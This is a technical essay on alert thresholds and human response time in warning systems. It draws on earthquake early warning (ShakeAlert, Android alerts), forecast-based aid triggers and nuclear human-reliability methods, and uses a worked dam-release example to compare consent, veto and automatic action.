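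A higher threshold reduces warning time because a fault takes many seconds to break, and the magnitude estimate grows as it does. ShakeAlert's MMI 4 area reaches 100 kilometres from the epicentre once the estimate passes 5.6. The MMI 5 area reaches that distance only at about 6.7, and in a large earthquake the estimate takes another five to ten seconds to get there. Raising a threshold causes a delay whenever the estimate is still climbing. In the flood system, if the water at the top gauge rises two centimetres a minute, raising the trigger by thirty centimetres uses up fifteen of the ninety minutes.

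McGuire and colleagues found that lowering the threshold further, from MMI 4 to MMI 3, enlarges the alert area three to five times but adds hardly any warning before strong shaking. The MMI 4 area is already large. At magnitude 7.0 it extends to about 300 kilometres, compared with 120 for MMI 5, so it covers roughly six times the area, much of it in no danger. McGuire and colleagues suggest that future alerts could favour speed near the epicentre and accuracy farther away.

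Public complaints have pushed the thresholds in both directions. In July 2019, Los Angeles's alert app sent no warning during two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest, although ShakeAlert had detected the second about 49 seconds before the strongest waves reached City Hall. The city then lowered the app's thresholds from magnitude 5.0 and light shaking to 4.5 and weak shaking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 quakes in 2 days, no warning from ShakeAlertLA* (2019). The seismologist Richard Allen told the newspaper that people "would rather have more information than less."

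The opposite problem arose in June 2026, when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts on well over a million phones, many of them in the distant San Francisco Bay Area, where most people felt nothing. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026), Robert de Groot of USGS explained that the low intensity threshold gives people near the epicentre more time but also widens the area of needless alerts. A magnitude threshold of 5.5 might not have prevented those alerts, since the earthquake slightly exceeded it.

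Thresholds cannot correct a bad estimate. ShakeAlert issued 41 public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023 and missed 12 earthquakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025). The software had put seven of the twelve in the wrong place and underestimated the other five.

### Android Earthquake Alerts

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts shows the damage that an underestimate can do in a tiered system. Outside the three ShakeAlert states, the system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in stationary phones and sends alerts for magnitudes of 4.5 or more. For most of its history it had two alert levels. "Be Aware", for expected shaking of MMI 3 or 4, is an ordinary notification that stays silent if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. "Take Action", for MMI 5 or more, takes over the screen and plays a loud sound regardless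 of the phone's settings. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* now also lists a middle level, "Be Ready", for MMI 4 shaking in a significant earthquake. This alert may override Do Not Disturb.

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. Google's system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, which corresponds to less than a twenty-thousandth of the energy. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. The system sent 469 of these alerts. About half a million people received Be Aware alerts, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was silenced. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one later the same day.

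The system detected the earthquake and sent alerts, but at too low a tier. This might have counted as a success in a simple tally of hits and misses, so designers who test a graded system should count a real emergency assigned to too low a tier as a miss.

Google's researchers later changed the algorithm. When they reran it on the first earthquake, it produced ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The replay shows that they fixed this error, but they changed the algorithm knowing which earthquake it had to handle. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that Earthquake Network, a smaller app that people choose to install, gave up to 58 seconds of warning in the same earthquake, so using phones as sensors was not the obstacle.

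A low threshold can compensate for an estimate that runs low. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed the Turkish recordings through EPIC, ShakeAlert's fast detection algorithm, and added realistic delays in reaching phones. EPIC first estimated magnitude 5.6 within five seconds and never went above 6.7, more than a full magnitude too low. Places with strong shaking would still have got up to 20 seconds of warning if alerts went out at MMI 3 or 4. Designers who know that their forecasts run low in the worst events can likewise either correct the forecast or lower the threshold.

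The figures published since then are better. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the typical error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. The system sends about 18 million alerts a month for some 60 earthquakes, according to *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Among people who gave feedback on an alert, 85 per cent had felt shaking, but only 36 per cent had received the alert before it began. The alert reached 28 per cent during the shaking and 23 per cent afterwards.

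In a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, Türkiye, in April 2025, Android's earthquake alert system detected the event in 5.3 seconds and alerted over 16 million users. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 per cent true positives and 99 per cent precision. The precision figure describes the alerts in one real earthquake and leaves out quiet days, so it is not comparable with the 1 per cent in the detector example. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google extended the alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 in October 2026.

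### Readiness and activation triggers

Humanitarian agencies use thresholds to release money and supplies days before a disaster. The Red Cross and Red Crescent and several United Nations agencies use forecast-based financing, in which a fund and an aid agency agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a budget. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the fund pays without a new appeal.

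Many of these agreements have two triggers. The readiness trigger uses a longer-range, less certain forecast and starts cheap preparations, such as checking the list of families who will receive cash, booking boats and moving supplies to a nearby warehouse. The activation trigger uses a later, more reliable forecast and releases the main budget, so that families can move their animals and buy food before the water arrives. If the forecast weakens in between, the agency stands down and has spent money only on preparations. In Bangladesh in July 2020, the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund released about $5.2 million under such an arrangement before the river flood peaked.

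The cost-loss rule explains why the triggers differ. Suppose that distributing aid costs $400,000 and prevents $800,000 of harm if the agency has prepared, but only $600,000 if it has not. The activation threshold for a prepared agency is $400,000 divided by $800,000, or 50 per cent. Preparation costs $20,000 and prevents an extra $200,000 of harm, so its threshold is 10 per cent. Some of the aid remains useful even if the flood does not arrive, since a poor family can still spend the cash. This reduces the real cost of a false activation and therefore lowers the activation threshold.

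The people who write the agreement make their main decision months before the emergency, as the committee behind the flood system did. Deciding in advance saves time, but a forecast that falls one point short of the trigger releases nothing. Some agencies therefore keep a separate route for emergencies that do not set off the trigger.

### Stopping the system from flickering

A single fixed threshold makes the system switch repeatedly between tiers when the forecast hovers around it. Suppose the forecast flood probability is 4.6, 5.3, 4.8, 5.4 and 4.7 per cent over five minutes. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the system would enter and leave the warning tier twice, and pump crews already on the road would have to turn back each time it left.

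The standard remedy, which engineers call hysteresis, is to set a lower threshold for leaving a tier than for entering it. Both thresholds can be calculated with the cost-loss rule. Starting a warning costs $100,000, but keeping it in force for another half-hour, with the crews already in town, might cost only $20,000. If the preventable loss is still $2 million, the system should enter the tier at 5 per cent and leave it only below 1 per cent. With the readings above, the system would enter the tier once and stay there.

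A minimum holding time has a similar effect. After entering the warning tier, the system might wait at least thirty minutes before moving down, even if the forecast improves. It should still move up immediately, because a delay would reduce lead time. If the forecast probability jumps from 4 to 60 per cent, the system should go directly to the critical tier.

ShakeAlert allows one short delay when escalating, but only for people far enough from the epicentre to have time to spare. Its Alert Pause sends alerts within about 100 kilometres of the epicentre at once, then waits five seconds while the estimate improves before extending them farther. In replays by McGuire and colleagues, distant sites lost those five seconds but still had around twenty seconds or more before strong shaking. The flood system applies the same principle by alerting riverside streets first.

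None of this helps with an action that happens once and cannot be recalled. LAist reports that ShakeAlert first estimated an earthquake off Malibu at magnitude 5.0, just enough for a Wireless Emergency Alert, and soon lowered it to 4.7, but thousands of phones had already sounded. For such actions a designer can require two successive readings above the threshold, which in the flood system delays the action by one minute once the gauges have switched to the faster rate. Two readings from one gauge filter out a passing wave or a burst of radio noise, but not a jammed sensor.

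### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A low threshold produces more false alarms, which cause overtime and detours and may also make people less likely to respond to the next alarm. The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed, and the best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, most of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where the false-alarm ratio had been higher. After adjustment for other influences, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that residents of counties with more false alarms took protective action less often.

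JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found the opposite. In their data, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed the ratio was high were more likely to take shelter. Surveys depend on what people remember or say they would do, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. But the casualty study did not measure what people were thinking, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that its adjustments did not account for.

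People seem more forgiving of earthquake alerts, though the evidence is weaker. Stogaitis reports that in Google's own survey, 79 per cent of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still rated it "very helpful". But people who dislike alerts can switch them off, which removes them from the survey. Most of these alerts also concerned a real earthquake too weak to feel, and people may forgive that more readily than an alert about nothing. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* (McGuire, 2025) describes research on the negative outcomes of alerting as limited. Results about the public also don't carry over to the duty engineer, who receives all 35 false alarms a year, while only a few reach residents.

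A designer can still calculate how much the disagreement matters. If one false alert makes one more resident in a hundred ignore the next real one, the future harm is 1 per cent of the $2 million that the real alert prevents, or $20,000. If it makes ten in a hundred ignore it, the future harm is $200,000. Adding this harm to the cost of a false alarm, while keeping the option of waiting for the second gauge, raises the threshold for an immediate phone alert from 9 per cent to about 11 per cent in the mild case and 23 per cent in the severe one. A single gauge alarm during a storm means a 16 per cent chance of a surge, which falls between the two. Residents should therefore get the alert at once in the mild case, and twenty-five minutes later in the severe case if the second gauge confirms the surge.

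## Calculating how long a person has to decide

The thresholds fix when the flood system asks for permission to open the dam gates. A subtraction then gives the time the engineer has to answer:

time available = lead time − detection − transmission − carrying out the action

Detection is the time the instruments need to turn the first physical sign of the hazard into an alarm. Transmission is the time needed to run any computer forecast, get the message to the person and send the command back to the equipment. The last term runs until the action has had its effect, and designers easily make it too short. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns of this in its 2022 method for estimating how often operators fail, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Operators who must cool a reactor finish only when temperature and pressure have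 fallen far enough, which usually takes much longer than working the controls. At the dam, the action ends when the reservoir has room for the surge.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

The table does the subtraction for three hazards. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Earthquake alert, 100 km from the epicentre | Water release from the dam | Evacuation before a storm surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 29 seconds | 90 minutes | 30 hours |
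| Detection | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Transmission | 5 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Carrying out the action | 10 seconds | 80 minutes | 18 hours |
| **Time available** | **8 seconds** | **5 minutes** | **8 hours** |

Destructive earthquake waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. Detection, transmission and taking cover use 21 seconds, including about ten for people to get under a table. About 100 kilometres from the epicentre, this leaves roughly eight seconds for a controller to approve the alert. At 60 kilometres the waves arrive after 17 seconds, so the time available for approval is minus four seconds. Even without a controller, people within about 74 kilometres can't finish taking cover before the waves arrive. A controller who took the full eight seconds would extend that limit to about 100 kilometres and nearly double the area inside it.

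At the dam, a storm has already put the system in its advisory tier, so it reads the gauges every minute and needs up to two minutes to get two successive high readings. Running the forecast and reaching the engineer take another three minutes. The gates open gradually over twenty minutes, because a sudden release would send its own wave through the campsite, and the reservoir then takes an hour to fall far enough. That leaves the engineer five of the ninety minutes to decide.

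Those five minutes are the small difference between two large numbers. If the surge travels 6 per cent faster than expected, they disappear.

A release that starts late still has some benefit. If the reservoir falls at a steady rate, each minute of delay loses a sixtieth of the $3 million benefit, or $50,000. An engineer who waits twenty-five minutes for the second gauge starts the release twenty minutes late and gets forty minutes of draining instead of sixty, which reduces the benefit to $2 million, the figure used earlier for a delayed release. The earthquake deadline is much stricter, because a person still crossing the room when the shaking starts has lost most of the benefit.

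For the storm surge, suppose forecasters expect the sea to overtop the wall in 36 hours, but gales will close the only bridge six hours before that, so the lead time for an evacuation is 30 hours. The mayor has eight hours to decide, which is enough to call a meeting and, if new forecasts come every six hours, to see one more. A designer can reasonably require human approval here. The main danger is that officials will treat the eight hours as a reason to wait for certainty.

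### Why an average is not enough

To tell whether the time available is enough, the designer has to compare it with the time required, which has four parts. At three in the morning, the engineer might take 30 seconds to wake and notice the alarm, 75 to read the gauges and the forecast, 45 to decide, and 30 to log in and send the answer. These invented figures add up to three minutes, which is less than the five minutes available.

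A person's response time varies from night to night. Suppose the engineer answers in two minutes on nine nights out of ten, and in twelve minutes on the tenth because the phone is in another room. The average is three minutes, but one answer in ten comes seven minutes late. Slow answers may also be more common during storms, because storms bring other calls and cut the power to the router.

Nuclear engineers have found the same pattern among trained crews. According to the NRC, most crews finish close to the typical time, but a few need far longer, for reasons that include fatigue, blocked routes, unfamiliar equipment and other events that need the same staff. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time required can hide the risk these differences create. The figure may also be wrong, because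 operators sometimes overestimate how fast they can act. NRC guidance on fires lists the accuracy of operators' timing estimates as a source of uncertainty.

Designers who borrow nuclear figures also risk counting time twice, because the time required in the NRC's method includes carrying out the action. If a designer has already subtracted the eighty minutes for opening gates and draining, the time required must exclude them.

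### The chance of being too late

IDHEAS-ECA treats both the time required and the time available as ranges with probabilities attached. The chance of being too late is

P(late) = P(time required > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

Here F(t) is the probability that the person finishes within a time t, and g(t) describes how likely each length of window is. The formula averages the probability that the person takes longer than the window, weighting each possible window by how likely it is. Analysts can also estimate this by simulation. NRC's software, which does not accept a single number for the time required, draws a million pairs of required and available times and counts how often the required time is longer.

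The method calculates the chance of a mistake separately, assuming that the person has enough time. The two combine as

P(failure) = 1 − [1 − P(mistake)] × [1 − P(late)]

*Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies the method to an imaginary nuclear fuel plant where a pipe or cylinder leaks uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive and radioactive gas, and a worker has 60 seconds to reach safety. The worker does not have to confirm anything for a machine, but still has to notice the leak, understand it and decide what to do before acting.

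| | Small room | Large hall | Outdoor tank yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the white cloud | 1–10 s | 1–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Understand that it is toxic | 0–7 s | 0–7 s | 0–7 s |
| Decide to leave | 2–15 s | 2–15 s | 2–15 s |
| Get out | 7–20 s | 15–50 s | 17–60 s |
| Average total | 31 s | 50 s | 56 s |
| Chance of being too late | 0.3% | 27% | 41% |

All three averages are under sixty seconds, so a designer who checked only the averages would have approved all three workplaces. The differences come entirely from the escape. The hall has a slippery floor and a door that opens with a badge, and the yard's gate has a 20-pound metal pin that the worker must lift.

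These percentages are rough because the times are the three analysts' own estimates, and the analysts disagreed widely. For the hall, their separate figures gave chances of 1, 2 and 50 per cent. The totals were also calculated on the assumption that a worker who is slow to notice is slow at everything else. If the four parts varied independently, the chance for the hall would fall from 27 to about 15 per cent. Franklin and colleagues also took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile to be four standard deviations wide, but on a bell curve it is only about 3.3. Correcting this raises the figure for the small room from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. These changes alter the percentages but not the ranking of the three workplaces.

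Even with unlimited time, the method put each worker's chance of failing through mistakes at 17 to 20 per cent, mainly because an estimated 14 per cent would stay to finish a job that was unsafe to abandon. With lateness included, the chance of failure was 20 per cent in the room, 39 per cent in the hall and 53 per cent in the yard. The engineer at the dam faces a similar conflict between protecting the town, which comes first, and protecting the farmers and campers below the gates.

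The midpoints of the first three rows add up to 17.5 seconds, more than twice the eight seconds a controller would have for the earthquake alert.

An older formula gives the chance of a late answer in one line. It belongs to a method called HCR/ORE, short for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiment, which the *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2011) include among their options for detailed analysis. Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, states it as

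P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(T / T½) / σ )

T is the time left to respond after subtracting the time needed to carry out the action. T½ is the median response time. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the response times, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Using logarithms gives the distribution of response times a long tail of slow responses.

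This example assumes a median answer time of 60 seconds and a spread of 0.6, both illustrative. For a window of 120 seconds, ln(120/60) is 0.693, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.155. About 87.6 per cent of the standard normal curve lies below that value, so roughly 12 per cent of answers come too late. The table gives the same calculation for other windows and two other spreads.

| Window | σ = 0.28 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1.09 |
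|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% late | 88% late | 74% late |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 seconds | 0.7% | 12% | 26% |
| 300 seconds | almost none | 0.4% | 7% |

The choice of spread matters most once the window is longer than the median. With a spread of 0.28, a designer who will accept 1 per cent of answers arriving late needs a window of just under two minutes. With a spread of 0.6 the window must be four minutes, and with 1.09 nearly thirteen.

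The outer columns come from nuclear data. NRC suggests a spread of 0.28 for control-room actions when an analyst has only a single estimate, but warns that this may be too low for work outside the control room. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) reports larger spreads. In experiments with control-room crews, the time within which 95 per cent of crews could finish was up to six times the median, which corresponds to a spread of 1.09. Short actions varied the most. Chang considers a ratio of two, or a spread of 0.42, a reasonable bound for long actions. Some of the extra spread comes from crews that first opened the wrong procedure and then corrected themselves, which NRC's method would count as a mistake. There are few measurements for work outside control rooms, and an engineer answering a phone at home is in a situation even less like the experiments. A spread of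 0.6 is therefore a cautious guess for the dam, and the true spread could be larger.

With a median of three minutes and a window of five, the engineer answers late 20 per cent of the time. Three complications raise that figure:

- Suppose the surge takes either 88 or 92 minutes to arrive, with equal probability. The window is then three or seven minutes, and the chance of a late answer is 50 or 8 per cent, an average of 29. An uncertainty of two minutes in ninety has raised the risk by almost half.
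- If the warning and critical tiers start together, the engineer may spend the first two minutes deciding whether to stop the phone alert. Three minutes remain for the dam, and half the answers come too late.
- If the engineer is out of reach on one night in twenty, the chance of a late answer rises from 20 to 24 per cent. It also can't fall below 5 per cent, however long the window.

All these figures measure whether a person answers in time, not whether the answer is right. A result of "99.6 per cent within five minutes" shows only that somebody will probably answer within that time. An engineer who approved every request after one second would never be late, but would open the gates every time a jammed gauge caused a false request. The formula also does not measure whether people judge worse when hurried, which requires separate experiments.

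### What regulators and standards allow

Regulators in several industries have set the minimum time a design must allow when it relies on a person to respond. These minimums range from a few seconds to half an hour.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers nuclear plant staff who must go out and operate valves or circuit breakers by hand during a fire. It treats an action as feasible if a crew can complete it in time, even if they succeed only once in three attempts, but as reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions.

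A drill cannot reproduce all of those conditions. Doors may be locked, handwheels stiff and floors wet, and the operator may start from the far side of the plant. The NRC asked a panel of six experts how much time such difficulties would add to a 24-minute drill in which two operators protected a cooling system. Their estimates of the total time ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. After working through several cases and allowing time for people to correct their own mistakes, the panel recommended that the available time be at least twice the time measured in the drill.

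NRC published the panel's reasoning but did not make the factor of two a general requirement. The earlier table shows why a single factor is a rough guide. A window of twice the median leaves 0.7 per cent of answers late if the spread is 0.28, but 12 per cent if it is 0.6. The dam fails the test in any case, because the five minutes available are less than twice the three needed. If opening and draining count as part of the job, as they do in NRC's definition, 85 minutes are available and 83 are needed, which is even further from a factor of two.

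**Reactor accidents.** Designers used the minimum times in *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an American Nuclear Society standard, to determine whether they could leave a safety action to an operator or had to automate it. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the intervals, in which n is the number of separate manipulations.

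| Expected frequency of the event | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 + n minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + n minutes | 14 minutes |
| Rarer than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 + n minutes | 26 minutes |

The intervals are based on simulator measurements and are long enough for about 95 per cent of responses. Rarer events get more time, presumably because crews take longer to recognise them. Regulators have accepted both longer and shorter times than the standard sets. Lee and colleagues compare how Korean and American analyses treated a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The Korean analyses assumed that operators would do nothing for 30 minutes. The NRC allowed the American plant on which the Korean plants were modelled to assume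 that operators would act after 10 minutes, although the standard would have required 14 for an event of that class.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits of manual actions. The society published it to replace the 1994 edition and reaffirmed it in October 2024.

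A real surge comes about once every three years in the flood example, so it would belong in the top row. Even in that row, the standard allows a trained crew, awake and at its panels, five minutes for diagnosis alone, whereas the engineer at the dam has five minutes for the whole response.

In chemical plants, safety engineers count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection only if the operator has enough time to act. In *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, counts ten minutes as enough for a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal, but still assumes that the response fails one time in ten.

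Such a rule assumes that the operator can attend to the alarm. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in under eleven minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is one every 2.3 seconds. Even if each alarm allowed ample time on its own, the operators had to handle all of them in the same eleven minutes. A designer should therefore calculate the time available for everything that reaches one person during an emergency, rather than for each alarm separately.

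**Handing over a car.** UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer and brake a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When such a system signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on.

Most drivers are faster than that. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 for those reading, but the slowest needed more than 20 seconds. Drivers would probably hurry more in a real emergency, though these times only measure when drivers took control, and a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane. When a collision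 is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself.

Airline pilots get the least time to respond. When two aircraft are on course to collide, the collision-avoidance system TCAS commands one crew to climb and the other to descend. Its calculations assume that a pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within two and a half if the command changes.

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared the pilot response that the system assumes with radar recordings of responses to real climb commands. Only 13 per cent of the responses were as quick and as strong as the system assumes. In 63 per cent the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24 per cent the aircraft went the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. The gap is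 still large, even though pilots train for this command regularly.

The short and long limits apply to different jobs. The pilot only has to carry out an instruction, "climb", while the reactor crew has to work out what has gone wrong, which is why the standard gives it minutes. An engineer at the dam who has to check the computer's request is doing the same kind of job as the reactor crew, so a designer who wants that check can't justify a short window by pointing to how fast pilots react.

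### What to do when the time is too short

Suppose the surge begins on a dry night, when the flood system still reads its gauges every fifteen minutes. Detection can then take sixteen minutes instead of two, which cuts the engineer's time to decide from five minutes to minus nine. Even if the engineer approved the release as soon as the request arrived, the reservoir would be ready nine minutes too late.

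A faster button cannot fix a shortfall in the time available, although designers often try it first. A large "approve" key on the phone might save the engineer twenty seconds of logging in, but that only reduces the time required. Even when the time available is positive, the response is usually the shortest of the four parts, and a quicker button mostly makes it easier to skip the other three.

Before changing the design, the designer should check whether the calculation was too pessimistic. The NRC accepts this argument for fires, but only from analysts who can show which assumptions were too cautious and by how much. If the deficit is real, the designer can deal with it in five ways.

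The system can give a person more time to decide by detecting the hazard earlier. Reading the gauges every minute all year would restore the missing fourteen minutes and require only some extra batteries. A new gauge ten minutes further upstream would add ten minutes, but estimates of how much water will reach the dam would be less certain.

People can prepare the decision in advance. NRC's guidance on fires distinguishes reactive actions, which operators take only after diagnosing a fault, from preventive ones, which they start as soon as they have located the fire because the decision is already in the procedure. The engineer and the farmers' representative could likewise agree at six in the evening, with a storm forecast, on the readings that would justify a release that night. At three in the morning the engineer would only have to check the readings against the list. Preparation reduces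 the time required, so it helps when the window is short but still positive. On the dry night, they would also have to agree in advance to let the system act without another call.

The operators can gain time to decide by shortening the action. If they lower the reservoir a little on the afternoon before a storm, the release at night might need forty minutes of draining instead of sixty, which would leave them twenty more minutes to decide. Some summer water would be lost on every false forecast, so this preparatory release needs its own row in the table of actions and its own threshold. NRC similarly suggests that, in a fire, a plant can send two people to do at the same time what one would do in sequence.

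The designer can automate the action. This is clearly right for an earthquake alert, since a false alert does little more than send people under a table for a few seconds. But the earlier sorting of actions kept the dam gates shut unless a person agreed. An operator who wants to automate the gates has to reconsider that decision, with better evidence from the gauges or a smaller release whose damage the farmers have accepted.

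Alternatively, the designer can give up the action. On the dry night, the flood system could stop requesting a release and use the roughly seventy minutes left after detection and transmission to evacuate the riverside streets. Similarly, the NRC expects nuclear plants to protect equipment by other means, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers, when a crew cannot complete a manual action in time. The town will lose some buildings without the release. But if the plan still depends on a release that nobody can approve in time, the pump crews and residents will be relying on reservoir space that will not be available.

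## Choosing between consent, veto and automatic action

Even when a person has time to answer, the designer must decide what the system does if no answer comes. With a consent gate, the system acts only if someone approves; with a veto gate, it acts unless someone objects; and with automatic action, it acts without asking. A consent gate can stop a dangerous action from being taken by mistake, but it also blocks a necessary one if the engineer misses the request. A designer can compare the three by estimating the average loss from each.

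### Comparing the three by expected loss

The comparison needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that the hazard is real when the system makes its request.
- L is the loss that the action averts if the hazard is real.
- C is the cost of the action if the hazard is not real.
- q is the chance that no answer arrives in time, calculated as in the previous section.
- d is the chance that a person who answers rejects a false request.
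- m is the chance that a person who answers rejects a true one.

The designer has to measure d and m with test requests. L here equals L in the cost-loss rule minus the action's own cost. For the dam release, C is still $1.2 million, but L falls from $3 million to $1.8 million.

An automatic action loses something only when the alarm is false:

automatic = (1 − p)C

A consent gate can lose in two ways. If the hazard is real, the action fails to happen when nobody answers, or when somebody answers and wrongly refuses. If the hazard is not real, the action goes ahead only when somebody answers and wrongly approves. The average loss is therefore

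consent = pL[q + (1 − q)m] + (1 − p)C(1 − q)(1 − d)

At a veto gate, silence does no harm in a real emergency but lets a false action through, so q moves from the first half of the formula to the second:

veto = pL(1 − q)m + (1 − p)C[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

The example below uses illustrative values of 0.7 for p, 100 for L, 0.6 for d and 0.05 for m. q is 0.124, the share of answers that arrive late when the window is two minutes and the median answer takes one minute. The last row gives the loss if the system never acts.

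| Arrangement | Average loss if a false action costs 20 | Average loss if a false action costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 6.0 | 120.0 |
| Consent gate | 13.8 | 53.8 |
| Veto gate | 5.9 | 60.0 |
| Never act | 70.0 | 70.0 |

When a false action causes little loss, the consent gate loses more than twice as much as either alternative. Of its total loss of 13.8, 8.7 comes from real emergencies in which nobody answered and the rest from the engineer's wrong decisions. When a false action causes a large loss, the consent gate does best and automatic action is worse than having no system.

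### What silence should mean

A person who does answer has the same effect at either gate, so those terms cancel when one formula is subtracted from the other:

consent − veto = q[pL − (1 − p)C]

The system should therefore act if the operator is silent when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, and not act when pL is smaller. In the example, the veto gate is better by 0.124 × (70 − 6), or 7.9, when a false action costs 20, and the consent gate is better by 0.124 × (120 − 70), or 6.2, when it costs 400. The two gates are equal at a cost of about 233.

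This result doesn't depend on d or m, so a designer can choose the timeout default without knowing how good the engineer's judgement is. The chance of silence, q, affects how much the choice matters but not which default is better.

Whether to ask the engineer at all depends on how well the engineer distinguishes true requests from false ones. A veto gate beats automatic action only if d/m is greater than pL/[(1 − p)C]. If a false action costs 20, the engineer must reject false requests at least 11.7 times as often as true ones. The ratio in the example is 12, so the veto adds almost nothing. A consent gate beats never acting only while pL(1 − m) is greater than (1 − p)C(1 − d). If a false action costs more than about 554, the false actions the engineer approves would do more harm than the true ones prevent, so the operator should remove the countermeasure.

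These boundaries can also be stated as probabilities. For the dam release, with the same engineer, they are:

| Probability that the surge is real | Arrangement with the lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| Below 22% | Do not ask |
| 22 to 40% | Ask, and keep the gates shut if nobody answers |
| 40 to 89% | Ask, and open the gates if nobody answers |
| Above 89% | Open the gates without asking |

The 40 per cent boundary is the release threshold from the cost-loss rule, because pL > (1 − p)C is the same condition in another form. If the flood system requests a release only when the probability has passed this threshold, then under the formula the gates should always open if the engineer does not reply. Requiring consent fits the formula only if the system asks earlier, while the evidence is still too weak to justify a release without the engineer's judgement. Yet the flood system keeps the gates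 shut at every probability unless the engineer agrees, a rule that needs a justification from outside the formula.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores delay within the window. A consent gate acts as soon as the person approves, whereas a simple veto gate waits for the whole window to pass. Suppose each minute of waiting loses one of the hundred units of benefit. In the example where a mistaken action does little harm, the veto gate's small advantage over automatic action disappears if the pause lasts longer than about eight seconds. A "go now" button helps because an engineer who agrees can end the pause early. The dam is less sensitive to delay because the release can wait for the full five-minute window.

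It also treats errors and silences as unrelated to the emergency. If two gauges share a fault but the designer treats them as independent, the system would open the gates automatically when the chance of a surge is really 8 per cent, which is too low even to ask the engineer for approval. An engineer who checks the request against the same two gauges will probably approve it, so d is lowest on the nights when the system is wrong.

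Silence can be related to the hazard too. Suppose real surges cut the engineer's phone line more often than false ones do, so that the chance of silence is q₁ in a real emergency and q₂ in a false one. The difference between the gates becomes

consent − veto = q₁pL − q₂(1 − p)C

The consent gate was better when a false action caused a loss of 400. With the same loss, the veto gate is better if the engineer is silent in 20 per cent of real emergencies and 10 per cent of false ones, because silence is then weak evidence that the hazard is real. Acting on silence avoids an expected loss of 14 from real emergencies and adds an expected loss of 12 from false ones, a net gain of 2.

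The formula's most serious omission is who has the right to impose the harm. It adds up losses as though one owner bore all of them, but the release protects the town by flooding other people's fields and campsite. No calculation can determine how much weight the harm from a release should carry, but if the operator doubles it, the probability at which the gates should open without a reply rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

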